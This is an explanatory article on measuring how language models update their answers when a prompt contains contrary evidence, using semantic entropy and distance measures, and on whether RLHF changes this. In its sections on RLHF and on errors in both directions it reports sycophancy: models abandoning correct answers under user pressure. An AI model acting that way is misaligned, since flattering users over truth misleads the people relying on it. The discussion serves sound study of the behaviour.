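# Measuring how much language models update on contrary evidence with semantic entropy, and whether RLHF reduces it

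## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a great deal of text and generates text by predicting what comes next. People often give a model documents along with a question, such as search results, files or notes from an earlier conversation. Sometimes a document contradicts the answer the model would have given without it. Researchers can measure how much the model's answers then change. They can also ask whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the answers change less. RLHF trains a model using human judgements of quality, and it helped turn raw text predictors into ChatGPT and its successors.

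Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers Canberra. The person then adds a passage to the prompt saying that the capital is Sydney, and asks again. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) runs almost exactly this test. It keeps the capital-city questions that a model answers correctly from memory, puts a sentence naming a wrong capital in front of each, and repeats the question. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) does much the same with capitals, official languages, company headquarters and athletes' sports. Recording only whether the answer changes from Canberra to Sydney is crude, because a model gives some probability to both.

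### A distribution over answers

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes as

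P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible reply. To sample a reply, it draws a token at random according to its next-token probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia ten times might get Canberra nine times and Sydney once.

A setting called temperature changes the probability of drawing each token. The software divides every score by the temperature T before applying the softmax. At T = 1 the model uses the distribution it learned, and as T approaches zero the top token takes nearly all the probability. Above 1 the distribution flattens, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example with four tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. From these scores, the first token's probability works out to 0.64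 at T = 1, 0.87 at T = 0.5 and 0.45 at T = 2. Two common filters, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw. An answer that a model gives 3% of the time at T = 1 may never appear at a low temperature, so a researcher who doesn't see "Sydney" in low-temperature samples can't conclude that the model would never give that answer at T = 1.

A model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Adding up the probabilities of all replies with the same meaning gives the probability of each distinct answer to a prompt. These probabilities form the answer distribution. Semantic entropy is a single number that measures how spread out this distribution is.

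The passage about Sydney changes the model's answer distribution only while it is in the prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An update, in this sense, is the change in a model's answer distribution when evidence is added to the prompt and the weights stay fixed. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) provides an early measurement of such changes. It defines a "persuasion score" for how much a context changes the log probabilities of the possible answers, and applies it to six sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models.

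Information in the prompt can by itself change a model's answers considerably. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes a system that looked up documents in a 2016 copy of Wikipedia before answering. It named world leaders of 2016 correctly 70% of the time and those of 2018 only 4% of the time. Replacing the stored copy changed the answers without retraining the part of the system that wrote them. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) studied learning that changes a model's weights. They trained small models on an artificial language for putting things in order, introduced new evidence, and let the models continue training on texts they had generated. This continued training allowed the evidence to spread to the models' other answers.

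### Odds, and what evidence is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence ought to move a set of probabilities, and it is easiest to use with odds. Suppose that before the passage a model gives Canberra 0.90 and Sydney 0.10. (Current models are probably much surer than that, but round numbers keep the arithmetic visible.) These are the prior probabilities, and the ones after the evidence are the posterior. The prior odds of Sydney against Canberra are 0.10 / 0.90, or 1 to 9. Suppose also that a passage like this one would be twenty times more probable if Sydney were the capital than if Canberra were. That twenty is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies by it:

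posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 20 ≈ 2.2.

Sydney should now have a probability of about 0.69. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds rise by the logarithm of twenty, 3.00, from −2.20 to 0.80.

The same evidence should produce the same log-odds shift wherever the model started, which is the main reason to prefer log-odds to a count of flipped answers. If a model starts with Canberra at 0.99, the same passage raises Sydney from 0.01 to 0.17 and leaves Canberra well ahead. A researcher who counted flips would call the first model persuaded and this one unmoved, though both updated by the right amount.

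Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used log-odds in this way. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions, which had been trained to act as assistants, whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by exactly the change in the stated prior log-odds. The base models shifted by less than this, and most of the post-trained models shifted by more. A stated share is simpler than a passage about Sydney, so the result does not transfer directly, but it is a reason not to assume that assistant training can only make answers harder to change.

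### What "belief" can mean here

There are philosophical reasons to doubt that a model updating on evidence is changing its beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. The standard for the internal states of a model trained only on text is how well they help to predict the text, so on this view such a model has no beliefs even if it contains an accurate picture of the world. Training on human feedback that rewards truthfulness could make truth the standard. If that is right, comparing a model before and after RLHF may mean comparing one that has no beliefs to revise with one that does.

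We can measure belief without settling that argument by using a weaker, operational definition, in which a belief is a stable pattern in the model's answer distribution. The pattern is stable if the model gives the same answers in roughly the same proportions when someone rewords the question or changes an irrelevant detail of the prompt. Hofweber and colleagues offer a related formula. For the question "Is it the case that p?", it divides the total probability of all the ways of assenting by the total probability of assenting or dissenting, which excludes evasive replies. They call the result revealed belief, and they concede that it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

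*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities are stable by moving one compelling piece of evidence to different places in an otherwise identical prompt. If the probabilities behave like beliefs, the order should make no material difference. A pattern that depended heavily on order would be a poor baseline for measuring anything else.

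The first limit of the operational sense is that a model may encode more than its answers use. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, and the classifiers could tell true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models' answers did not use that information. The answer distribution therefore describes what a model returns, and interpreting its inner states requires further evidence.

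The other limit is that an answer distribution does not show how firmly the model holds it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, explain this with a coin. An observer who starts with no view about the coin and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next head a probability of (k + 1) / (n + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give 0.5, so the difference between the two observers shows only after another toss. If it lands heads, the first observer should move to 0.60 and the second to 0.51.

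Language models weigh old evidence inconsistently. Li and colleagues gave nine models the same 64 tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as counts, and calculated from the models' later shifts how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. The correct figure is 64 for both formats. The models' figures ranged from 20 to 53 for the written-out record and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and larger models did no better. A model that answers Canberra every time may therefore be easy or hard to move, and the researcher has to find out by presenting contrary evidence, meaning text that supports another answer.

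### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. Olmo 3, a family of fully open models, was pre-trained on nearly six trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Pre-training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. A passage about Sydney presumably influences such a model because documents tend to be internally consistent.

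Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective but trains the model on example requests with good replies, rewarding it for imitating those replies. After SFT, the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

Preference tuning comes next, and RLHF is its original form. People compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then generates new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but needs no reward model or new replies. It directly raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Both methods reward what the judges liked, so they reward truth only to the extent that the judges notice it and care about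 it.

In the last stage, outcome-reward reinforcement learning, a program checks whether, for example, the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or code passes its tests, so the reward does not depend on human preferences. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this kind of training. An instruct model, the version developers release for use, is a base model that has gone through SFT and usually some mixture of the later stages.

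That order is a simplification. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 that run through many rounds, or train about ten specialist models and distil them into one. Comparing a base model with its instruct version therefore measures the combined effect of all the training in between, including RLHF. Olmo 3 is useful because its developers released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every stage.

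### Stubborn or pliable

RLHF could plausibly either reduce or increase how much models update on contrary evidence. It could reduce updating because preference tuning favours some replies over others, which may concentrate so much probability on one answer that a contrary passage has little effect. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled repeated answers from Qwen3-14B and found that they all fell into a single group on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the instruct model. RLHF could instead increase updating if judges prefer replies that agree with them, because the reward model would learn to score agreement highly. Training would then encourage sycophancy, which is moving towards a user's view because the user holds it.

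A result that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use helps to sort this out. In an idealised version of RLHF, the tuned model gives each reply its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), and then rescales so that everything adds up to one. Here r is the reply's reward and β the strength of the training. For two replies, one naming Sydney and one naming Canberra, it follows that

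new log-odds = old log-odds + β × (reward for Sydney − reward for Canberra).

The prompt with the passage and the prompt without it each have their own reward gap. If judges favour Canberra by the same margin in both, training adds the same constant to the log-odds in both, so the shift caused by the passage does not change. But the model starts further from Sydney, so training that raised the probability of Canberra from 0.90 to 0.99 would produce fewer flips in the example above. A researcher might well report stubbornness, even though the passage shifted the log-odds as much as before. The update would shrink only if judges penalised Sydney more heavily when the passage was there, and would grow only if they rewarded going along with the passage.

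Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula makes both expectations more precise. Shapira and colleagues also show that the push towards agreement nearly disappears where the starting model already gives almost all its probability to one side, so questions about capital cities may be a poor test of pliability.

### Errors in both directions

A model that updates too little is of no use with new documents. Given this year's list of heads of government, it will still name last year's. One that updates too much will repeat whatever it reads on a mistaken web page or hears from a confident user, which could do real harm in medicine or law. The right amount of updating depends on more than whether the new information is accurate. The passage about Sydney is false, but a reader who found it in a good encyclopaedia and had no other information would be right to take it seriously.

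In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in four instruct models. In one condition, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" without giving evidence. In the other, the prompt included a reference note supporting the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers under pressure 70.5% of the time on average, and corrected wrong ones after a note 60.7% of the time. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 17.1% and 53.7%. The two behaviours can therefore vary separately between models, but changing one without the other through training was harder. On one fact-checking dataset, using DPO to train Llama not to give in to pressure cut its rate of doing so by 32.9 percentage points, but also cut its rate of correction after a note by 53.7 points. The training would have looked successful if only the first rate had been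 measured.

A full test of whether RLHF reduces updating needs a measure over meanings, evidence whose content and strength the experimenter controls, and the same model before and after preference tuning. Each of the experiments above meets only some of these requirements. Liu groups sampled answers and follows models from stage to stage, but shows them no contrary evidence. Pandere and colleagues control the evidence, but they compare base with instruct models, which differ in more than preference tuning. Ma and colleagues control the evidence and measure before and after DPO, but their preference data targets the behaviour under test. They also record only the model's single most likely reply, so they miss any shift in probability too small to change that reply.

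## How to compute semantic entropy for one question

To measure an update, a researcher first estimates the distribution of a model's answers to a single prompt, usually by sampling several replies and grouping them by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty based on these groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised the calculation and tested it on more models and subjects. Both papers use semantic entropy to predict which of a model's answers are wrong. Measuring updates requires the answer distribution itself, and some settings that work well for catching errors distort it.

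### The procedure

For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Shannon's formula for entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The result is zero when one answer has all the probability, and ln k when k answers are equally probable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Semantic entropy applies this formula to semantic clusters, which are groups of replies that mean the same thing:

1. Sample several replies to the same prompt, changing only the random seed. Ten is the usual number.
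2. Test pairs of replies for entailment in both directions: if the first is true, must the second be true, and the reverse? The test needs the question as well as the replies. "Canberra" alone entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" it entails the full sentence.
3. Build the clusters. The first reply starts one. Compare each later reply with one member of every existing cluster, add it where entailment holds both ways, and start a new cluster if it fits nowhere.
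4. Estimate the probability of each cluster.
5. Put those probabilities into the formula.

Suppose ten samples produce ten different wordings, six of which mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne.

| Meaning | Wordings might include | Replies | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra", "It's Canberra" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3065 |
| Sydney | "Sydney", "The capital is Sydney" | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3612 |
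| Melbourne | "Melbourne" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2303 |

The last column adds up to a semantic entropy of 0.898 nats. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give ln 10, or 2.303 nats, the maximum for ten samples, even though six of the replies agree.

The example estimates each cluster's probability as its share of the samples. This version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the replies. They used it for GPT-4, whose interface did not return token probabilities at the time. The likelihood-weighted version needs those probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the wordings in each cluster, then divides by the total so that the cluster probabilities sum to one. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. Combining the two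 Paris answers gives clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 nats.

The two founding papers also differ in the last step. The 2023 formula takes a plain average of −ln p over the clusters, while the 2024 formula weights each cluster's −ln p by the cluster's probability, as Shannon entropy does. For the shares in the table, the 2023 formula gives 1.339 and the 2024 formula gives 0.898, so values from the two formulas are not comparable.

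### How well it detects errors

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed could have produced a different answer. They asked six instruct models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families questions about trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and arithmetic, as well as questions from real Google searches, all without supporting passages. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at a temperature of 0.1 for GPT-4 to mark as right or wrong.

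The main score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 and entropy over wordings averaged 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687. The counting version of semantic entropy did about as well as the likelihood-weighted one.

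Kuhn and colleagues had earlier reported AUROCs of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model reads a passage first. They used OPT-30B, a base model. On TriviaQA, it produced an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The number of distinct meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

Later evaluations are less favourable to semantic entropy. *BEACON* (2026) combines many signals to detect errors, and semantic entropy was the strongest of them but scored only 0.595 on its own. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on twelve open models that take images as well as text. Semantic entropy with ten samples averaged 0.71, as did asking the model to judge its own answer, which took less than a fifth of the computation. Kernel language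 entropy, which replaces the clusters with a graph of how closely the replies are related, reached 0.74.

These scores matter less for measuring updates than they might seem to. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) tested several entropy estimators on five text models and found that most of the alternatives detected errors better than either standard version of semantic entropy. It also notes that such comparisons test only whether wrong answers rank above right ones, not whether the entropy estimates are accurate. A mediocre error detector can still describe the answer distribution correctly.

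### Errors that repeat in every sample

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Sydney every time, its estimated semantic entropy is zero, the same as if it had always answered Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address answers that are consistently wrong, for example because the training data contained a common misconception.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all meant the same as the model's most likely reply. On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the model and dataset. On errors that varied between samples, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92. Some of that gap follows from the definition, because semantic entropy measures variation in meaning and the self-consistent errors were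 chosen for having almost none.

In nine instruct models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer as size increased, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. The repeated errors also differed between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) likewise finds that whether a prompt produces a confidently repeated error depends on the model.

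*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends comparing the answer with external evidence as the most direct check for errors of this kind. A model would also gain most from updating on a good document in these cases. A researcher who chose high-entropy questions for an experiment on updating would miss many of these cases, and would probably miss more with preference-tuned models, which more often give answers with the same meaning in every sample.

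### Deciding which answers mean the same

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) divides methods of this kind into a test that compares pairs of replies and a formula that turns the comparisons into a score, and identifies the test as the bottleneck. A small mistake in the test can change the score considerably. The entropy in the example is 0.898 nats, but it would rise to 1.280 if the test wrongly put two of the six Canberra replies in a separate cluster, and fall to 0.673 if the test merged Melbourne with Sydney.

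Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model fine-tuned to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. They checked 300 replies by hand and found its judgements 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) audited a larger model of the same family and found it 94% accurate. Most of its mistakes came from putting wordy refusals and statements of ignorance into separate clusters, although they all amounted to "I don't know". That could bias a comparison between two models if one declines to answer more often.

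The strict rule of entailment in both directions can separate answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The exact date entails the year but not the reverse, so the procedure put these answers in two clusters and overestimated the uncertainty. For longer texts, they used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

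Entailment models can also be inconsistent. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, note that a model may match reply A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Because the procedure compares each reply with only one member of a cluster, the result can then depend on the order of the replies.

A general-purpose language model can do the judging instead. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. They asked it about one pair at a time. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model sort all the replies in one call and tells it to ignore hedging, so it groups "I guess Paris is the capital of France" with "Paris is the capital city of France". Ignoring hedges makes sense when the aim is to record which answer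 the model gives, but a model that starts to hedge after reading a contrary passage has arguably changed its answer a little.

The third option is to convert each reply into a vector with a sentence encoder and group vectors that lie close together. The encoder runs once per reply, whereas the number of entailment tests can grow with the square of the number of replies (*HEDGE*, 2025). *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal et al., 2026) replaced entailment with this clustering on four models and lost little accuracy in detecting errors. But the limit on how loose a cluster could be was set separately for each model and dataset, using the value that detected errors best. Falcon-7B-Instruct tended to get a stricter limit than LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, so part of any difference between their entropies could come from the limits.

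When almost every reply names one item from a short list, as with questions about capital cities, a model judge or even a search for the names is probably enough to group the replies by meaning. A careless search would misclassify "Canberra, although many people think it's Sydney". A comparison between models or prompts has to use the same grouping method throughout.

### Temperature and answer length

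Kuhn and colleagues detected errors best at a sampling temperature of 0.5, which balanced the accuracy of replies against their variety. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 with a top-k filter of 50 and a top-p filter of 0.9, and did not find their method particularly sensitive to these settings.

The sampling temperature and filters such as top-p affect the estimate of the answer distribution. For one-token answers, halving the temperature squares the odds between two answers. If a model gives Canberra odds of 9 to 1 over Sydney at T = 1, the odds become 81 to 1 at T = 0.5, and semantic entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.07 nats. Filters can distort the estimate more, because they can remove an answer entirely. A top-p filter of 0.9 keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If Canberra has a probability of 0.92, the filter removes Sydney, which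 then never appears however many samples are drawn. Sampling at T = 1 without filters avoids both problems.

Answer length also matters. Seifi and colleagues found that models often repeat the same short answer, even at T = 1. Ten sampled replies formed 1.4 to 2.3 clusters on average for multiple-choice questions, and 5.2 to 5.6 for free-form ones. On short answers, the highest entropy at any single token detected errors slightly better than semantic entropy did (0.75 against 0.73) and needed only one extra reply.

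Long answers are hard to compare because two paragraphs can agree on some facts and disagree on others. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on short biographies of 21 people, they therefore split the biographies into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy across its questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but poorly aimed questions caused most of the procedure's errors. An experiment on updating can usually avoid this procedure by asking for one short answer.

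A long reply is less probable than a short one simply because it contains more tokens. To adjust for this in the likelihood-weighted version, both founding papers use length normalisation, which replaces a reply's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This can greatly distort the model's odds. Suppose "Canberra" takes two tokens and has a probability of 0.5, while an eight-token sentence naming Sydney has a probability of 0.01. Length normalisation changes these values to 0.71 and 0.56, which reduces the odds from 50 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the practice has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. Raw probabilities or counts are better for measuring updates.

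### What ten samples cannot show

If the other meanings have a combined probability of q, the chance that n independent samples miss all of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. For ten samples, this chance falls to 5% when q is 0.259. So after ten answers with the same meaning, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of other meanings is still about 26%. If Sydney had all of that probability, the true semantic entropy would be 0.57 nats, but the estimate would be zero.

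| Identical answers | Upper limit on other meanings (95%) | Chance of missing an answer with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.003% |

Researchers sometimes report the single-cluster rate, the share of questions on which all samples fall into one cluster. As the last column implies, two such rates are comparable only if they come from the same number of samples. If a model gave one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 on every question, its expected single-cluster rate would be 35% with ten samples and 12% with twenty.

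Even when the samples disagree, the counting version is too low on average, because rare meanings tend not to appear. A standard approximation for the shortfall is (k − 1) / (2n) nats, where k is the number of possible meanings and n is the number of samples. With three meanings and ten samples, this is 0.1 nats. The approximation fails when there are many rare meanings.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the error in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. A model's true semantic entropy is unknown, so they used the likelihood-weighted estimate from 100 samples as a stand-in and compared it with the counting estimate from ten samples. For Mistral-7B, the mean squared error was 0.59 on HotpotQA, a general-knowledge set, and 2.04 on biomedical questions, which can have many acceptable answers. Because the shortfall grows with the number of meanings,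 it does not cancel out in a comparison. Ten samples will make a model that spreads its answers widely and one that rarely varies look more alike than they are.

Using likelihoods does not automatically solve the problem. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty measures, notes that both standard approximations underestimate semantic entropy. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues illustrate one reason with a question about whose coronation William Walton's march *Crown Imperial* was for. In their first scenario, the sampled replies have a total probability of 0.8. In the second, every probability is halved, so the total is 0.4. Dividing by the total gives the same cluster probabilities in both scenarios, 0.625 for George VI and 0.125 for each of three alternatives, so the entropy is 1.07 nats in both. This calculation leaves out the probability of replies that were not sampled,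 which is 0.2 in the first scenario and 0.6 in the second. Their measure spreads this missing probability over all possible meanings, including one for answers not yet seen, and gives entropies of about 1.27 and 1.52 nats.

### Correcting for unseen meanings

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the diversity of a forest's insects from a small catch, and several corrections come from their work. The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of unseen meanings is f₁ / n, where f₁ is the number of meanings that appear exactly once and n is the number of sampled answers. In the example, only Melbourne appears exactly once, so the estimate is 1 in 10.

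Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen turned this into a correction for entropy. It first multiplies every observed share by the estimated coverage, here 0.9, which gives 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. It then divides each term of the entropy formula by the chance that a meaning with that probability would appear in n samples at all:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / (1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ).

A meaning with a probability of 0.09 has only a 61% chance of appearing in ten samples, so the correction increases its term by more than half to account for similarly unlikely meanings that did not appear. This raises the entropy estimate from 0.898 to 1.057 nats.

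McCabe and colleagues combine the Good–Turing idea with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the replies entail one another. With ten samples, this hybrid reduced the mean squared error for Mistral-7B on the biomedical questions from 2.04 to 0.73. McCabe and Huang's later estimator, SENECA, starts with a guess at the number of unseen meanings and finds a missing probability m such that, when the shares are adjusted for m, the expected missing probability is also m. In simulations with ten samples, it had the lowest error of eight estimators whenever there were more possible answers than samples.

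Most of these methods don't change the plain-counting estimate when all ten answers agree. Because no meaning appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing probability is zero, and so is the Chao–Shen entropy. McCabe and Huang show that SENECA also gives the same result as plain counting in this case. The 26% limit still applies, but the sample doesn't show what else the model might answer.

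A Bayesian estimator can return a positive value because it includes a prior assumption about how many meanings are possible. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Dirichlet prior, which has the effect of adding some imaginary samples of each possible meaning to the real ones. With one imaginary sample per meaning, the paper's basic formula gives ten identical answers an expected entropy of 0.25 nats if two meanings are possible and 0.47 if three are. This difference comes entirely from the prior. The paper uses a separate set of questions to estimate how likely each number of meanings is. The correction could mislead if those questions don't resemble the ones in the experiment, or if two models share a prior that suits only one of them.

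Their method can also stop sampling once the estimate is precise enough, and it matched the error detection of the original estimators with 59% of the samples. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this method in *Efficient Hallucination Detection* by setting a separate prior for each prompt. They also change important words in earlier replies to find new meanings, then reweight the results because the altered replies don't come from the model's own distribution. At small sampling budgets, their version needed about half as many samples as existing methods.

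When token probabilities are available, Ciosek and colleagues also use a lower bound that does not depend on the prior. A meaning's probability must be at least the sum of the probabilities of its distinct wordings seen so far. If the model gives the exact reply "Canberra" a probability of 0.97, including the token that ends the reply, then all other meanings together have at most 0.03, even after a single sample. Without token probabilities, it would take about a hundred identical answers to establish the same limit.

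## How to turn answers before and after the evidence into a measure of updating

An experiment on updating produces two sets of replies to each question, one from the prompt without the passage about Sydney and one from the prompt with it. The difference in semantic entropy between the two sets does not measure the update, because entropy depends on how widely the probability is spread across answers, not on which answers have it.

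### Why a change in entropy is not an update

Suppose a model answers Canberra nine times and Sydney once, and with the passage in the prompt it answers Canberra once and Sydney nine times. The semantic entropy is 0.325 nats in both cases. A researcher who recorded only the entropies would conclude that the passage had no effect, although it moved 80 percentage points of probability from Canberra to Sydney. If the model instead gives each answer five times with the passage, the passage moves half as much probability, but the entropy rises by 0.368 nats.

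The sign of the entropy change also doesn't show whether the model moved toward the evidence. Suppose the model starts with five Canberra answers and five Sydney answers, and the evidence supports Sydney. Entropy falls by 0.368 nats whether the model moves to nine Sydney answers and one Canberra answer or to nine Canberra answers and one Sydney answer.

Real documents produce the same problem. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system adds documents to the prompt. In all nine comparisons, semantic entropy fell when a document changed the model's answer for the worse, for example from 5.476 to 4.683, even though the paper's premise is that uncertainty should rise in such cases. Entropy probably fell because the models gave the new answer more consistently than the old one.

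### Clustering both sets of replies together

If a researcher clusters the two sets separately, the result is two lists of shares, say 0.9 and 0.1 each time, with nothing to link a cluster in one list to a cluster in the other. The remedy is to cluster all the replies together:

1. Sample the same number of replies from each prompt, with the same settings.
2. Pool them and sort the whole pool into semantic clusters.
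3. For each cluster, count the replies that came from each prompt, and divide by the number of samples per prompt.

The two answer distributions then cover the same list of answers, and any standard measure of distance applies.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* to check that training models to add phrases such as "it is likely that" to their answers had not changed the answers themselves. For each trivia question, they sampled 20 replies under each of two conditions, had a language model sort the 40 replies by meaning, and compared the share of replies with each meaning between conditions. They compared OLMo2 13B before and after the training, and also compared the same model under two different prompts, which is the same kind of measurement as comparing a model's answers before and after it sees evidence.

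When the prompt contains evidence, some replies are hard to classify. For example, "According to the passage, Sydney" reports the passage's answer without clearly endorsing it. Asking for a short answer makes such replies rarer, and the researcher should decide how to classify any that remain before looking at the results. The judge should probably see the question but not the passage, so that the passage can't influence which replies the judge treats as equivalent.

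### Three measures of the change

Let pᵢ be the share of replies in cluster i without the evidence, and qᵢ the share with it. Total variation distance adds up the changes in all the shares and halves the result:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

It is the amount of probability that moved from some answers to others, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Jensen–Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions to get a mixture m. It is the entropy of that mixture minus the average entropy of the two originals:

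JSD = H(m) − ½ [H(p) + H(q)].

The divergence is zero for two identical distributions and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for two that share no answers. Dividing by ln 2 rescales it to between 0 and 1. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) gives an example of two partly overlapping distributions with a divergence of 0.27 nats, or 0.39 after rescaling.

The log-odds shift uses only the original answer and the answer the evidence supports:

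shift = ln(q_Sydney / q_Canberra) − ln(p_Sydney / p_Canberra).

| Canberra and Sydney replies, before → after | Entropy change | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (nats) | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 → 1, 9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.368 | +4.39 |
| 9, 1 → 5, 5 | +0.368 | 0.4 | 0.102 | +2.20 |
| 5, 5 → 9, 1 | −0.368 | 0.4 | 0.102 | −2.20 |
| 5, 5 → 1, 9 | −0.368 | 0.4 | 0.102 | +2.20 |

All three measures rank the complete switch above the move to an even split. (The 0.368 in the Jensen–Shannon column matches the entropy changes only because the mixture in the complete switch happens to be an even split.)

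Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret, and it covers every answer, including ones the evidence never mentioned. It works well for detecting whether anything changed. But it doesn't indicate the direction of the change, as the last two rows show, and it depends heavily on the model's starting probabilities. The passage with a likelihood ratio of twenty should move 59 percentage points of probability if Sydney starts at 0.10, but only 16 if it starts at 0.01.

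Jensen–Shannon divergence also covers every answer and has no direction, but it gives more weight to answers the model never gave before. If the probability of "Sydney" rises from 0 to 0.10, the divergence is 0.036 nats. If it rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the divergence is only 0.005 nats, although total variation is 0.1 in both cases. Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore useful for detecting when a passage has introduced a new answer.

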